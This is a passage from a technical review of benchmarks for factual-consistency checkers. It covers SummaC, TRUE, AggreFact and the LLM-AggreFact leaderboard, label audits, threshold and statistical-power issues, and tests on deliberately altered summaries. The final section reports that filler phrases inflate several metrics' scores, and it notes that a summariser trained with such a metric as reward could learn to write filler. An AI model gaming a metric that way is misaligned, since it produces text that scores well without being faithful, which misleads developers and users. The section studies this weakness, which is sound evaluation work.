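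Balanced accuracy doesn't make up for having few examples of the rarer label. If a metric labels a share $s$ of $n_c$ consistent texts correctly and a share $t$ of $n_i$ inconsistent ones, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n_c}+\frac{t(1-t)}{n_i}}$$

Polytope's test set has only about 42 consistent summaries under SummaC's rule. A balanced accuracy of 63% on this set has a 95% interval of about ±8 points, compared with ±2 points for 82% on FRANK.

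SummaC-Conv averaged 74.4% over the six datasets, 5 points more than QuestEval, the best earlier metric. Laban and colleagues used bootstrap resampling to compare each of their metrics with the best earlier one on each dataset. They applied a Bonferroni correction for the several tests within each dataset, but apparently not for repeating the tests across six datasets.

| Dataset | Best earlier metric | SummaC-ZS | SummaC-Conv | Significant differences |
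|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoGenSumm | 63.4% (DAE) | 70.4% | 64.7% | SummaC-ZS ahead |
| XSumFaith | 63.3% (name matching) | 58.4% | 66.4% | SummaC-Conv ahead |
| Polytope | 70.3% (QuestEval) | 62.0% | 62.7% | QuestEval ahead |
| FactCC | 75.9% (DAE, FactCC) | 83.8% | 89.5% | Both ahead |
| SummEval | 72.5% (QuestEval) | 78.7% | 81.7% | SummaC-Conv ahead |
| FRANK | 82.1% (QuestEval) | 79.0% | 81.6% | None between QuestEval and SummaC-Conv |
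| Average | 69.4% (QuestEval) | 72.1% | 74.4% | Both ahead |

Most of SummaC-Conv's 5-point average lead over QuestEval comes from one dataset, FactCC, where it won by 23 points. Without FactCC, the average lead would be 1.5 points. Laban and colleagues had trained SummaC-Conv on artificial errors from the FactCC project and tuned it on FactCC validation data. This can't fully explain the 23-point gap, because SummaC-ZS, which has no trained layer, also beat QuestEval on FactCC by 17 points.

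### TRUE: four tasks and no thresholds

TRUE pools 11 datasets, which cover dialogue, fact verification and paraphrasing as well as summarisation, and range from 235 to 63,054 examples. It reports the area under the ROC curve (AUC) to avoid choosing thresholds. AUC depends only on how well a metric ranks consistent texts above inconsistent ones, not on how common each label is.

Three metrics performed almost equally well, with average AUCs of 81.5 for the entailment model ANLI, 81.4 for SummaC-ZS and 80.7 for Q², the question-answering metric for dialogue. The next best metric averaged 72.2. These averages exclude two fact-verification datasets that overlap with SummaC-ZS's training data. In bootstrap tests, the best metric significantly outperformed the runner-up on six of the 11 datasets, with ANLI leading on three and Q² on the other three. Averaging the three metrics' scores raised the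 AUC to 86.0, so they must often make different mistakes.

An average score can hide differences between datasets. On BEGIN, a collection of dialogue replies, simple word overlap had an AUC of 86.4 and beat all three leading metrics. Consistent replies in BEGIN share far more words with their source than inconsistent ones do, so a metric can do well there without detecting subtle errors.

### AggreFact: sorting summaries by the age of the system

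Many of the summaries in these benchmarks came from systems that were outdated by 2022. AggreFact pools nine datasets and sorts their summaries into three groups by the age of the system that wrote them. The older systems include the pointer-generator network of 2017, the middle group is early Transformer models such as BERTSum and GPT-2, and the newer systems are BART, PEGASUS and T5. Older systems wrote 70% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries in the test set, so an overall average mostly measures how well metrics detect errors made by those systems.

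These are balanced accuracies for metrics from 2023 or earlier, with a separate threshold for each dataset and age group. AggreFact leaves out DAE's result on older XSum summaries because DAE's training data included them.

| Metric | CNN/DM, older | CNN/DM, middle | CNN/DM, newer | XSum, older | XSum, newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 80.3% | 69.1% | 61.6% | 60.5% | 65.9% |
| SummaC-Conv | 78.9% | 69.8% | 70.3% | 67.5% | 67.0% |
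| SummaC-ZS | 76.3% | 76.5% | 63.3% | 53.3% | 56.1% |
| ChatGPT, yes-or-no prompt | 74.3% | 64.5% | 66.2% | 60.1% | 62.6% |
| DAE | 69.7% | 67.9% | 59.4% | – | 73.1% |
| QuestEval | 65.2% | 64.3% | 63.7% | 59.7% | 61.6% |

On CNN/DailyMail, the five trained metrics scored about 10 points lower on newer systems than on older ones. The AggreFact paper attributes this to older systems making obvious errors, such as repetition, that newer systems no longer make. The metrics' average also fell within single datasets, from 74% to 64% in SummEval and from 71% to 61% in FRANK, so the drop is probably not caused by the age groups drawing on different datasets with different annotators. There was no such drop on XSum, so newer systems' errors are not always harder to detect.

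No metric performed best on every group of summaries. QAFactEval did best on older CNN/DailyMail summaries, SummaC-Conv on newer CNN/DailyMail summaries, and DAE on newer XSum summaries. When each metric used a single threshold on the newer summaries, DAE was significantly better than every other metric on XSum in paired bootstrap tests. On CNN/DailyMail, QuestEval scored highest but was not significantly better than the other trained metrics.

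The CNN/DailyMail comparison has little statistical power because only 57 of the newer systems' test summaries contain an error. By the formula above, a balanced accuracy of 65% on the newer systems' test summaries would have a 95% interval of roughly ±6.5 points. The published intervals of ±3 to ±4 points look too narrow.

A few summaries can change the averages considerably. The newer CNN/DailyMail group includes 34 summaries from Polytope, and every metric's published score on them is a multiple of 1/34, which implies that all 34 have the same label. Balanced accuracy here is therefore the share labelled correctly. SummaC-ZS labelled 33 correctly and QuestEval 6. Without these 34 summaries, QuestEval would lead SummaC-ZS by 5.6 points in the newer CNN/DailyMail group instead of 0.4.

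### LLM-AggreFact: claims from language models

*MiniCheck* (2024) introduced LLM-AggreFact, which pools ten datasets of claims paired with source documents. The claims come from Wikipedia, models' written reasoning, answers by chatbots and search engines, and summaries of news, interviews and council meetings. Most are single sentences. The benchmark keeps only those AggreFact summaries that newer systems wrote. If a document supports only part of a claim, the claim counts as unsupported.

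The builders excluded datasets with deliberately generated model errors because they wanted naturally occurring ones. They also excluded FActScore's biographies, because the human checkers may have consulted different articles from the ones a program would retrieve. When they had to split a dataset themselves, they kept all responses to the same question in the same half. The public leaderboard now includes an eleventh dataset, RAGTruth, which supplies 16,371 of the 29,320 test claims.

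### What separate thresholds hide

Suppose a metric gives consistent CNN/DailyMail summaries a score of 0.9 and inconsistent ones 0.7. On XSum, where summaries use fewer of the article's words, the corresponding scores are 0.5 and 0.3. A threshold of 0.8 for CNN/DailyMail and 0.4 for XSum labels every summary correctly, and the AUC is perfect on both datasets. But no single threshold can average more than 75% balanced accuracy across the two. A threshold of 0.8, for example, labels every XSum summary inconsistent.

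Real metrics behave in a similar way. In AggreFact, the best thresholds for every metric were higher on average for CNN/DailyMail than for XSum. *MiniCheck* compares tuned thresholds with one fixed at the midpoint of each metric's range, usually 0.5:

| Metric | Tuned per dataset | Fixed midpoint | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 72.2% | 70.4% | −1.8 |
| SummaC-Conv | 71.3% | 62.1% | −9.2 |
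| SummaC-ZS | 70.4% | 67.9% | −2.5 |
| QAFactEval | 69.4% | 66.5% | −2.9 |
| DAE | 68.5% | 64.9% | −3.6 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 75.1% | 74.7% | −0.4 |

A fixed threshold suits a developer who has no labelled examples of the texts to be checked. With a fixed threshold, SummaC-Conv drops from third to last among these six metrics, so its tuned score would give such a developer too much confidence in it. However, the midpoint of a range is an arbitrary threshold, and a metric that does badly at it may still rank texts well. A developer with a few hundred labelled texts could set a better threshold.

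Opitz (2024), in *Schroedinger's Threshold*, tested metrics on nine of TRUE's datasets. To label each dataset, he used a logistic curve fitted to the metric's scores on the other eight. ANLI had the highest AUC, but Q² had the highest accuracy, 75.0% against 74.0%. The ranking depends on how the threshold is fitted. When Opitz used only datasets from the same task, ANLI came fifth with the logistic curve but first with a single cut-off chosen to minimise errors.

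Some of the changes in rank have a simpler cause, which is that Opitz measured plain accuracy. BLEU rose from last place by AUC to second by accuracy on XSumFaith, with 89.8%. A program that labelled every summary inconsistent would score the same, because 89.8% of those summaries are inconsistent.

### The leaderboard in 2026

An early, undated post by the maintainers of the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard, *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, named the 7-billion-parameter model MiniCheck-7B as the leader. *HalluGuard* (2025) gives that model's average as 77.4%. Hobbs and Hinson's *GauntletScore* (2026) gives the best published average as of 15 November 2026 as 79.45%. The top five are all "decision models", which answer a closed question with a probability instead of writing text. Hobbs and Hinson are founders of the company that sells GauntletScore, their own system, which combines the answers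 of up to three models and counts a contradiction only when two of them agree.

| Checker | Average of 11 | CNN/DM | ExpertQA | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 79.5% | 76.5% | 60.0% | 87.8% |
| nimble-v4-max | 79.5% | 67.6% | 60.4% | 90.5% |
| Clef | 79.0% | 67.3% | 59.0% | 87.3% |
| Decider v1.2 | 78.7% | 65.5% | 60.6% | 89.0% |
| Jev 1.13.0 | 78.7% | 67.2% | 59.9% | 87.0% |
| d1-ultra | 78.5% | 63.9% | 60.2% | 89.2% |
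| MiniCheck-7B (earlier leader) | 77.4% | 65.5% | 59.2% | 84.0% |

Progress has been uneven across datasets. RAGTruth alone accounts for almost a third of nimble-v4-max's gain over MiniCheck-7B. On ExpertQA, which contains answers to specialists' questions, GPT-4 scored 59.2% in 2024 and the current leaders score about 60%. Since such different systems all score near this low level, the labels may be part of the problem.

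The leaderboard publishes no confidence intervals. A paired test needs both checkers' verdicts on every claim, so a paper that takes its rivals' scores from the leaderboard, as *HalluGuard* does, cannot run one from those averages alone. Hobbs and Hinson used a paired bootstrap to compare GauntletScore with two of its component models, and it beat them by 1.66 points (95% interval 0.80 to 2.53) and 2.17 points (1.29 to 3.06). Its 0.37-point lead over the third, a general-purpose frontier model, was not significant on a sample of 2,992 claims. Hobbs and Hinson also call GauntletScore and nimble-v4-max statistically indistinguishable, but they did not run a paired test between them.

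Those interval widths suggest that a lead of about 0.9 points would be significant between two checkers that overlap as much as these do. The five best published systems are within one point of each other, so their order is mostly uncertain, especially after correcting for ten pairwise comparisons. *ThinknCheck* (2026) reports 78.1% for a model with one-seventh as many parameters as MiniCheck-7B. Its 0.7-point lead over MiniCheck-7B could be due to chance, but matching a much larger model would still be useful.

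Equal weighting makes the average depend heavily on a few texts. With 11 datasets, labelling one more text correctly raises the average by

$$\frac{100}{2 \times 11 \times n}\ \text{points}$$

where $n$ is the number of texts in that dataset with the same true label. One of the 57 inconsistent CNN/DailyMail summaries is worth 0.08 points, more than GauntletScore's lead of 0.06 over nimble-v4-max. One of RAGTruth's 15,102 supported claims is worth 0.0003. GauntletScore caught 33 of the 57 summaries and the better of the two models it beat caught 21. CNN/DailyMail accounts for half of its lead over that model.

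Models with similar balanced accuracy can also make different mistakes. On the sample of 2,992 claims, the frontier model scored 79.6% and one of the decision models inside GauntletScore scored 78.7%. The frontier model accepted 80% of supported claims and caught 80% of unsupported ones. The decision model accepted 90% and caught 68%, so it would suit someone who mainly wants to avoid false alarms.

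All 11 datasets appeared by 2024, so none contains text from a current model, which AggreFact's results make a concern. Hobbs and Hinson cite hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2% for the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI on the company Vectara's leaderboard in October 2026. Vectara calculates these rates with an automatic metric, and tests on older models' text cannot show whether such a metric is accurate on newer models' text. Newer sets of human labels exist, such as those for the research reports in *DeepFact* and the chatbot claims that Niwa and colleagues collected, but each covers only one kind of text.

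### Breadth against mixed definitions

Pooling datasets helps show when a metric works well on only one of them. FactCC's trained classifier scored 75.9% on its own dataset in SummaC but below 64% on the other five. But even a broad benchmark may not cover the texts a developer cares about. MiniCheck-7B averages 77.4% on LLM-AggreFact, but *ThinknCheck* reports that the same model scored 50.0%, no better than guessing, on scientific claims from the SciFact dataset.

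A drawback of pooling many datasets is that "inconsistent" means different things in different datasets. TRUE includes PAWS, whose annotators judged whether two sentences were paraphrases. A sentence that omits a detail is not a paraphrase of the original, but it can still be consistent with it. TRUE acknowledges this but keeps PAWS because its non-paraphrases usually contradict the original. TRUE also excludes opinions and small talk from its definition of factual information, yet it counts BEGIN's generic replies as inconsistent, even though a generic reply may contain no factual claim.

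Error types are even harder to combine across datasets than yes-or-no labels. AggreFact maps four datasets onto one set of error types. The proportions of each type differed greatly between XSumFaith and FRANK, although the two datasets cover the same summaries, partly because FRANK's categories did not fit the shared ones well. A claim that a metric is good at detecting one type of error may therefore hold only for that type as one dataset labels it.

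Mixed definitions of error matter less when a metric leads on nearly every dataset, because the lead then doesn't depend on any one definition. Current leads are rarely that consistent. GauntletScore beats nimble-v4-max on six of the 11 datasets and loses on five. A developer choosing between them can learn more from one or two datasets with texts like their own and a suitable definition of error than from the average, provided those datasets contain enough examples of both labels.

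## Audits that relabel the benchmarks

Some summaries appear in more than one dataset, so pooling datasets can also reveal conflicting labels. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* reports that removing duplicates from AggreFact uncovered 100 summaries with different labels in two datasets. Of these, 98 had conflicting labels in FRANK and XSumFaith, and the other two in FRANK and SummEval.

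FRANK and XSumFaith give conflicting labels to 98 XSum summaries. That is at least 9.8% of the summaries they share, because FRANK contains only 1,000 from XSum. Both datasets label only about one XSum summary in ten consistent, and two people labelling at random at those rates would disagree on about 17% of summaries. If the shared summaries are typical, Cohen's kappa between the two sets of labels is about 0.4 at most. High agreement among XSumFaith's three trained annotators (a kappa of 0.80) did not ensure that their labels matched those of FRANK's crowd workers.

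When a test set contains two copies of a summary with conflicting labels, every metric must get one of them wrong. The AggreFact researchers settled the 100 conflicts by their own judgement. Duplicates can expose errors only where datasets overlap, and later audits have used language models to look for errors elsewhere.

### Using models to find suspect labels

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, took statements and source documents from 14 datasets. Eleven were those of LLM-AggreFact, and the other three contain scientific claims, claims that require facts from several documents, and claims about complex sources such as tables. The audit ran as follows:

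1. A language model discarded about 42% of the statements because they seemed uncheckable on their own, and a word-overlap filter removed another 3% that nearly copied the document. The researchers sampled equal numbers of supported and unsupported statements, which left 1,749 examples after they removed duplicates.
2. Four models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) judged every example and explained their verdicts. At least one contradicted the original label on 40% of the examples.
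3. Three LLM judges, all GPT-4o-mini with different prompts, checked whether the explanation covered the whole statement, whether it led to the verdict, and whether each step was sound. Explanations for 344 examples passed all three checks.
4. Two of the paper's authors read each of the 344, which took about four minutes per example. They answered whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything about it was debatable.

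The original label counted as wrong if both readers accepted the reasoning and saw nothing debatable, which happened with 117 of the 1,749 examples (6.7%). Both readers rejected the reasoning in 68 cases, and the remaining 159 examples (9.1% of the 1,749) counted as ambiguous.

The published counts imply that at least about 70 of the 117 corrections changed "unsupported" to "supported". The change was largest for CNN/DailyMail summaries, where the number of unsupported examples fell from 47 to 21. Label errors at this rate could easily change the order of the top systems on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard, where a few CNN/DailyMail summaries can change a system's score by more than the gap between two systems.

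Seo and colleagues warn against applying their 16% figure to the original datasets, because they filtered and rebalanced the examples first. In a separate test, their filter rejected 85 of 100 claims from RAGTruth, the largest dataset in LLM-AggreFact. The filter used only the statements, not their documents, so it rejected "The band will be inducted anyway", although a reader with the document could probably tell which band was meant.

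### Kinds of ambiguity

Seo and colleagues sorted the 159 ambiguous examples into four kinds, with 2.5% left over:

| Kind | Share | The document | The statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | Describes a fashion photographer called Richardson | Names him as Terry Richardson |
| Linguistic | 29.6% | Quotes a betting company calling its tweet a joke that meant no offence | The company apologises for the tweet |
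| Knowledge | 20.1% | Lists the consonant ɲ in the Araona language | Araona has the Spanish ñ |
| Numerical | 10.1% | Gives American men's average weight as 197.9 pounds | The average is around 198 pounds |

People could reasonably disagree about whether the betting company apologised. The weight example is much less doubtful, since 197.9 is "around 198" by any ordinary standard. An example could count as ambiguous if only one reader found it debatable, so the 9.1% partly reflects how cautious the readers were.

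Better instructions could settle many of these cases, for instance by allowing rounding or specifying how much outside knowledge an annotator may use.

### How the ranking changed

Seo and colleagues then scored models on the original 1,749 examples and again after correcting wrong labels and dropping ambiguous examples. These are macro-F1 scores for the top five models, all from early 2025 or before. "R1-distilled" models were trained on DeepSeek R1's written reasoning.

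| Model | Original labels | After the audit | Ambiguous examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) | 9.4 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 2.5 32B | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) | 8.7 |
| R1-distilled Llama 3.3 70B | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) | 11.1 |

Some of these changes in rank could be due to chance. If two models give different verdicts on about a fifth of the examples, a gap needs to be a little over 2 points to be significant. By that standard, MiniCheck's original lead over o1 was not significant, and neither were the two R1-distilled models' leads over MiniCheck after the audit. But o1 went from 0.7 points behind MiniCheck to 4.2 points ahead, which is too large a change to dismiss. If macro-F1 is treated as accuracy, about half of that change comes from dropping the ambiguous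 examples and half from correcting the labels.

### Whom the design favours

People read an example only if at least one of the four models disagreed with its label, so wrong labels that all four agreed with stayed in the benchmark. These labels can distort a comparison even if the readers make no mistakes.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 wrong labels, of which language models detect 50 and a metric of a different type detects the other 50. The two are equally accurate on these examples, and each scores 50 out of 100 against the original labels. If an audit then corrects only the 50 labels that language models dispute, a language model scores 100, because it gains credit on those 50 and still gets credit for agreeing with the other 50 wrong labels. The other metric scores 0, because it loses credit on the corrected examples and still gets none for the errors that it alone detected. In a benchmark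 the size of this one, the audit would create a gap of nearly 6 percentage points between two equally accurate checkers.

To guard against this, Seo and colleagues left the four models that had disputed the labels out of the comparison. This removes the most direct advantage, but not the advantage of models related to those four. OpenAI made o1 and two of the four, and another of the four is a Llama model, like one of the two R1-distilled models. Part of MiniCheck's training data also came from Llama 3.1 405B.

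The prompt may matter more than who made the model. The detectors and the language models in the table all used the same instructions, which counted a statement as supported if the document strongly implied it. o1 accepted 86% of the ambiguous statements with that prompt, but only 60% with a stricter prompt and nine worked examples, close to MiniCheck's 56%. MiniCheck's fall therefore partly reflects a stricter standard of support than the one the audit used to find suspect labels.

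The same selection explains why o1 scored only 9.4 on the ambiguous examples, far worse than tossing a coin. These examples were in the set because a similar model had contradicted their labels, so a low score was to be expected. Seo and colleagues suggest instead that datasets label such cases differently.

The human readings are also weaker evidence than the final counts suggest. The two readers initially agreed on only 52.4% of the examples. The researchers reviewed 171 cases where the readers disagreed and revised some of the answers. Readers also saw the model's explanation, which three judges had already approved, but no argument for the original label. The instructions encouraged them to consult ChatGPT, though not to trust it fully. The readers still rejected 68 explanations, including one that took "motion carries" in council minutes to mean that the vote was unanimous.

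### Label errors in TRUE

*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) audited four of TRUE's datasets with a similar method but stronger blinding. GPT-4 and PaLM 2, each with four prompts, labelled 160 examples from each dataset. Two authors then read the examples where the models' combined verdict contradicted the original label, without seeing either label.

| Dataset | Labels the models disputed | Labels the readers found wrong | Lower 95% limit for the whole dataset | Disputes in which the label was wrong |
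|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSumFaith | 39.4% | 16.9% | 11.6% | 43% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% | 15.8% | 62% |
| VitaminC (fact verification) | 17.5% | 8.1% | 4.4% | 46% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% | 3.0% | 28% |

Some of the labelling errors are hard to defend. One BEGIN reply said that Hillary Clinton was "the nominee in 2016", which the source states, yet it was labelled "inconsistent". A PAWS sentence that changed a man's twin, Charles, to his "twin father" was labelled "consistent".

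Overall, the models were wrong in slightly more than half of the disputes, so replacing every disputed label with the models' verdict would have added more errors than it fixed. But when the models' confidence exceeded 95%, the original label was wrong more than two-thirds of the time.

The readers' kappa was 0.49 before they discussed their differences and 0.85 afterwards. In 69% of the changes, a reader changed a label from "consistent" to "inconsistent", usually after the other had pointed out an error. A single reader in a hurry would therefore probably have missed many errors.

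Minimally screened crowd workers were too unreliable to do this relabeling. Nahum and colleagues also paid MTurk workers to label 400 of the examples and rejected almost half of the submissions for poor work. Fleiss' kappa among the accepted answers was still only 0.07. Of the examples that all three workers called consistent, 38% were inconsistent according to both the original and the corrected labels.

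Correcting the labels changed the ranking of nine models from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4's area under the ROC curve rose from 0.81 to 0.93, which took it from third place to first. DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model that Nahum and colleagues had trained on other examples from the same four datasets, fell from 0.84 to 0.80 and from second place to eighth. They think it had learned the errors in its training labels. It classified about 36% of both the correctly labelled and the mislabelled examples as consistent, although 58% of the mislabelled ones were consistent.

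That explanation is plausible, but the design would have favoured GPT-4 anyway. Unlike Seo and colleagues, Nahum and colleagues kept the models that had found the label errors, GPT-4 and PaLM 2, in the comparison. Every correction replaced a label that the two had jointly rejected with the one they had chosen, so their combined accuracy could only rise, and it went from about 72% to 85%. Models that had not helped to find the errors, such as Llama 3 and Mistral, also improved by about 0.1 in area under the curve. This could mean that the old labels led to underestimates of language models' accuracy, or that language models tend to disagree with the same labels.

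### Checking accepted claims as well as rejected ones

A fairer sample includes examples that nobody has disputed. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (October 2026) used such a sample to audit VeriScore, a metric that extracts claims from a long answer and checks them against web search results. Two of the authors labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. VeriScore had accepted about as many of these claims as it had rejected.

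Both authors judged that 24 of the 300 were not claims. For example, VeriScore had extracted bare song titles from a singer's biography and counted them as supported facts. A benchmark that only labels whether each claim is supported would miss this problem, because it treats every extracted item as a claim.

On whether the web evidence supported a claim, the two authors agreed 78% of the time. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. Its scores are therefore probably too low. If those rates held for all claims, a text in which VeriScore accepted 35% of the claims would really have support for

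$$0.97 \times 0.35 + 0.35 \times 0.65 \approx 57\%$$

The rates come only from claims on which the authors agreed, which are probably the easier ones, so the 57% is a rough estimate. Auditing only the rejected claims would have revealed the 35% error rate, but not that accepted claims were nearly always right.

### What the labels leave unsaid

Whether a label is correct can also depend on conditions such as the date. Niwa and colleagues argue that benchmarks for fact-checking against the world leave too many of these conditions unstated. None of the 14 earlier datasets they compared recorded the date on which each label was supposed to hold. In their own benchmark, the answers to 46% of the questions can change over time, for instance when a company changes its policy, so a model that contradicts an old label may have newer information.

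The choice of evidence also affects the labels. When *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* checked biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search, Wikipedia supported only two-fifths of the claims that the web had supported. Two of the systems it tested ranked below the untrained model with web search but above it with Wikipedia. This can happen even if both sets of labels are correct.

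Niwa and colleagues also object to counting every claim equally. They labelled each claim as a direct answer to the user's question or as background. Given the full source page, Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy of six models (74.6%), but on direct answers it scored 67.0%, below GPT-5.1's 70.7%. The overall score doesn't show this difference because background claims outnumber direct answers by about 2.5 to 1.

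These objections are weaker when the task is to compare a summary with its source, because the source fixes both the evidence and the date, although importance still matters.

### Why a paired test cannot detect a shared bias

A paired test assumes the reference labels are correct. Random label errors mostly shrink the gap between two metrics, but errors that all disadvantage one metric can reverse their ranking.

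Suppose exactly one of two metrics, A and B, is right on each of 200 summaries, A on 120 and B on 80. A's advantage comes from catching pronouns that refer to nothing, an error FRANK's crowd workers often missed. Suppose also that 40 of the 200 labels are wrong.

| Label errors | Summaries credited to A | Summaries credited to B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 80 |
| 40, spread at random | 112 | 88 |
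| 40, all on errors that only A caught | 80 | 120 |

In the last row, McNemar's test favours B with a p-value of about 0.006, although A is the better metric. More generally, let $w$ be the share of these summaries on which A is truly right, $e_A$ the share of wrong labels among them, and $e_B$ the share of wrong labels among the rest. The share credited to A is

$$w(1-e_A) + (1-w)\,e_B$$

This depends on the two error rates, and adding more summaries will not bring it closer to $w$. With ten times as many summaries and the same bias, the p-value in favour of the wrong metric would be practically zero.

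Other paired tests have the same limitation. The bootstrap resamples summaries together with their labels, and a permutation test swaps the metrics' scores but leaves the labels unchanged. Correcting for multiple comparisons does not remove this limitation either.

Detecting a shared bias requires labels from another source, for a sample that the metrics under comparison did not help to choose. Seo and colleagues left 1,405 examples unread, including about 350 that a model had disputed but whose explanations had failed the judges' checks. If a share $u$ of the unread labels is wrong, the total error rate is

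$$\frac{117}{1749} + \frac{1405}{1749}\,u \approx 6.7\% + 0.8u$$

Reading a random 200 of them would give an estimate of $u$. If none had wrong labels, $u$ would be below about 1.5% with 95% confidence. Any wrong labels found would also show whether the original audit had favoured models that resemble its detectors. At four minutes per example, this would take each reader about 13 hours.

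## Tests on deliberately altered text

A researcher who changes "approved" to "rejected" in a correct summary knows that the new version contains an error, so the label does not depend on crowd workers, who may miss errors. The two versions are otherwise identical, so if a metric scores them differently, the changed word must be the reason. In a correlation study, a difference in scores could instead come from the style of the system that wrote each summary. However, the researcher chooses which errors to insert, and summarisers may make different ones.

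### Five conditions for a good metric

Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020), in *Go Figure! A Meta Evaluation of Factuality in Summarization*, set five conditions for a factuality metric:

- Boundedness: completely factual summaries score highest, and summaries that share no facts with the document score lowest.
- Sensitivity: the score changes as the number of errors grows.
- Robustness: the metric detects different kinds of error.
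- Generality: the metric also works on other kinds of text.
- Commonsense: the scores correlate with human judgements.

To test the first four, the researchers took 500 reference summaries each from XSum, CNN/DailyMail and SAMSum, a collection of chat conversations. A program inserted up to one, two or three errors per summary. It swapped a name for another from the same document or from elsewhere in the collection, changed a pronoun, negated a verb or replaced an adjective with its opposite. For example, the Irish prime minister became Canadian or French. Sensitivity is the slope of the line through the average scores $\bar{M}_i$ at each error level $i$:

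$$\left|\frac{\sum_i (i-\bar{i})(\bar{M}_i-\bar{M})}{\sum_i (i-\bar{i})^2}\right|$$

The absolute value hides the direction, so a metric that rewards errors can look as sensitive as one that penalises them. In one example, a summary that falsely said a driver asleep on a motorway was "found awake" had a ROUGE-1 score of 45.3 against the article, compared with 44.3 for the correct version. The false version scored higher because it also copied some wording from the article.

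The number of errors at each level also varies. Many short summaries contain nothing the program can change, so with name and pronoun errors, only 59% of XSum summaries at level 1 had any error. Each further level added about 0.5 errors on XSum and 0.7 on CNN/DailyMail. A metric whose score fell by the same amount per error on both datasets would therefore look over a third more sensitive on CNN/DailyMail.

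The unaltered XSum references are a poor example of a factual summary too, since Maynez and colleagues found unsupported content in 77% of them.

### Inserted errors and real ones

For the fifth condition, the researchers had 500 T5 summaries annotated for factual errors, 250 from XSum and 250 from SAMSum. The metrics' correlations with these annotations were close to zero. FEQA, the question-answering metric, had a perfect −1.00 correlation with the number of inserted errors on XSum, but its correlation with the annotations of real XSum summaries was 0.04.

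The correlation of −1.00 is weaker evidence than it appears because it is calculated from only three average scores. It would be −1.00 whether the averages were 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78 or 0.80, 0.50 and 0.20. With three points, even a correlation of 0.99 is not significant at the 5% level. Averaging over 500 summaries also removes nearly all the variation between individual summaries that makes real errors hard to detect.

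Noise in the annotations cannot explain the correlation of 0.04. One in-house expert did most of the annotation, and Krippendorff's alpha among three annotators was 0.32 on a trial of 30 summaries. If one person's judgement is roughly that reliable, a perfect metric would still have reached a correlation of about 0.57. The use of a single model to write all the summaries probably matters more, because a metric could not raise its correlation by telling systems apart. FRANK also reported low correlations after controlling for the system.

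### How far surface features go

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, asked how well a program could predict human labels without checking any facts. They gave a small neural network six features of each summary:

- overlap in word pairs with the source
- the share of its names that appear in the source
- the similarity of its sentences to source sentences
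- the share of new words
- the share of new sentences
- how much shorter it is than the source

The network was trained on some datasets and tested on others. It did about as well as QuestEval, SummaC-Conv and UniEval (a trained metric that answers yes-or-no questions about a text) on summaries of documents, and better than all three on summaries of dialogue. It did worse than AlignScore, MiniCheck and ChatGPT-DA, which prompts GPT-4 for a score. All these metrics date from 2024 or earlier.

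In a 2025 revision, Ramprasad and Wallace sorted the examples by how well a classifier of this kind predicted their labels. The metrics did worst on the examples the classifier got wrong. This could mean that the metrics rely on the same surface features as the classifier. It could also be that an error in otherwise copied wording is hard for any reader to spot, or that the examples the classifier got wrong include more wrong labels. If 7% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, about the rate that Seo and colleagues found, and a classifier identifies the truth 70% of the time, then about 15% of the examples on which it disagrees with the label would be mislabelled, compared with only 3% of the rest. A perfect metric would then appear to be 85% accurate on the first group and 97% accurate on the second.

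### Harmless edits and real corrections

Altering the summaries can help distinguish between these explanations. Ramprasad and Wallace took faulty summaries written by language models and paired each with a version that a person had corrected with as few changes as possible. They also had GPT-4 make edits to the faulty summaries that should leave the error in place, such as paraphrasing, shuffling the sentences or adding an irrelevant sentence from the source. Separately, they added filler such as "the document discusses", a phrase common in summaries that the metrics score highly.

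| Metric | Real correction | Irrelevant source sentence | Filler about the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuestEval | No change on average | Large rise | Little change |
| SummaC-Conv | Small rise at most | Large rise | Rise |
| UniEval | Small rise | About the same as for a correction | Rise |
| AlignScore | Clear rise | About the same as for a correction | Rise |
| MiniCheck | Clear rise | Smaller than for a correction | Rise |
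| ChatGPT-DA | Clear rise | Smaller than for a correction | Fall |

On average, QuestEval's score did not change when someone fixed the error in a text. Human labels alone would not have revealed this failure, because QuestEval came first in one of AggreFact's comparisons.

Whether adding a sentence from the source to a summary is harmless depends on what the score means. If the score is the share of supported statements, adding a supported statement should raise it. Laban and colleagues' example summary, with one faulty sentence out of three, scored 0.67. Adding a copied sentence that scores 0.99 would raise that to 0.75. The new score is correct as a proportion, but a developer who rejects summaries below 0.7 would now accept this summary with the same error in it.

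The filler results are harder to defend, because "the document discusses" is not a complete statement. Adding filler to a summary raised the scores of the four susceptible metrics by 0.10 to 0.15 points on average, about as much as a real correction. In one example, which the researchers call cherry-picked, the AlignScore for a sentence about the PlayStation 4 rose from 0.33 to 0.76 when they added a sentence saying that the summary followed from the document. But a sentence about complex topics needing "a multifaceted approach" lowered every metric's score. ChatGPT-DA was resistant to the filler in the table, but its score rose when the researchers replaced the whole summary with a disclaimer that interpretations may differ.

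For scale, the researchers compared summaries by large models such as GPT-4 with summaries by smaller ones, using 115 document-summary pairs. Replacing the summary with a stock phrase raised scores on the entailment and specially trained metrics three to eight times as much as using a larger model did. A developer who used such a metric as a training reward could end up with a system that writes filler.

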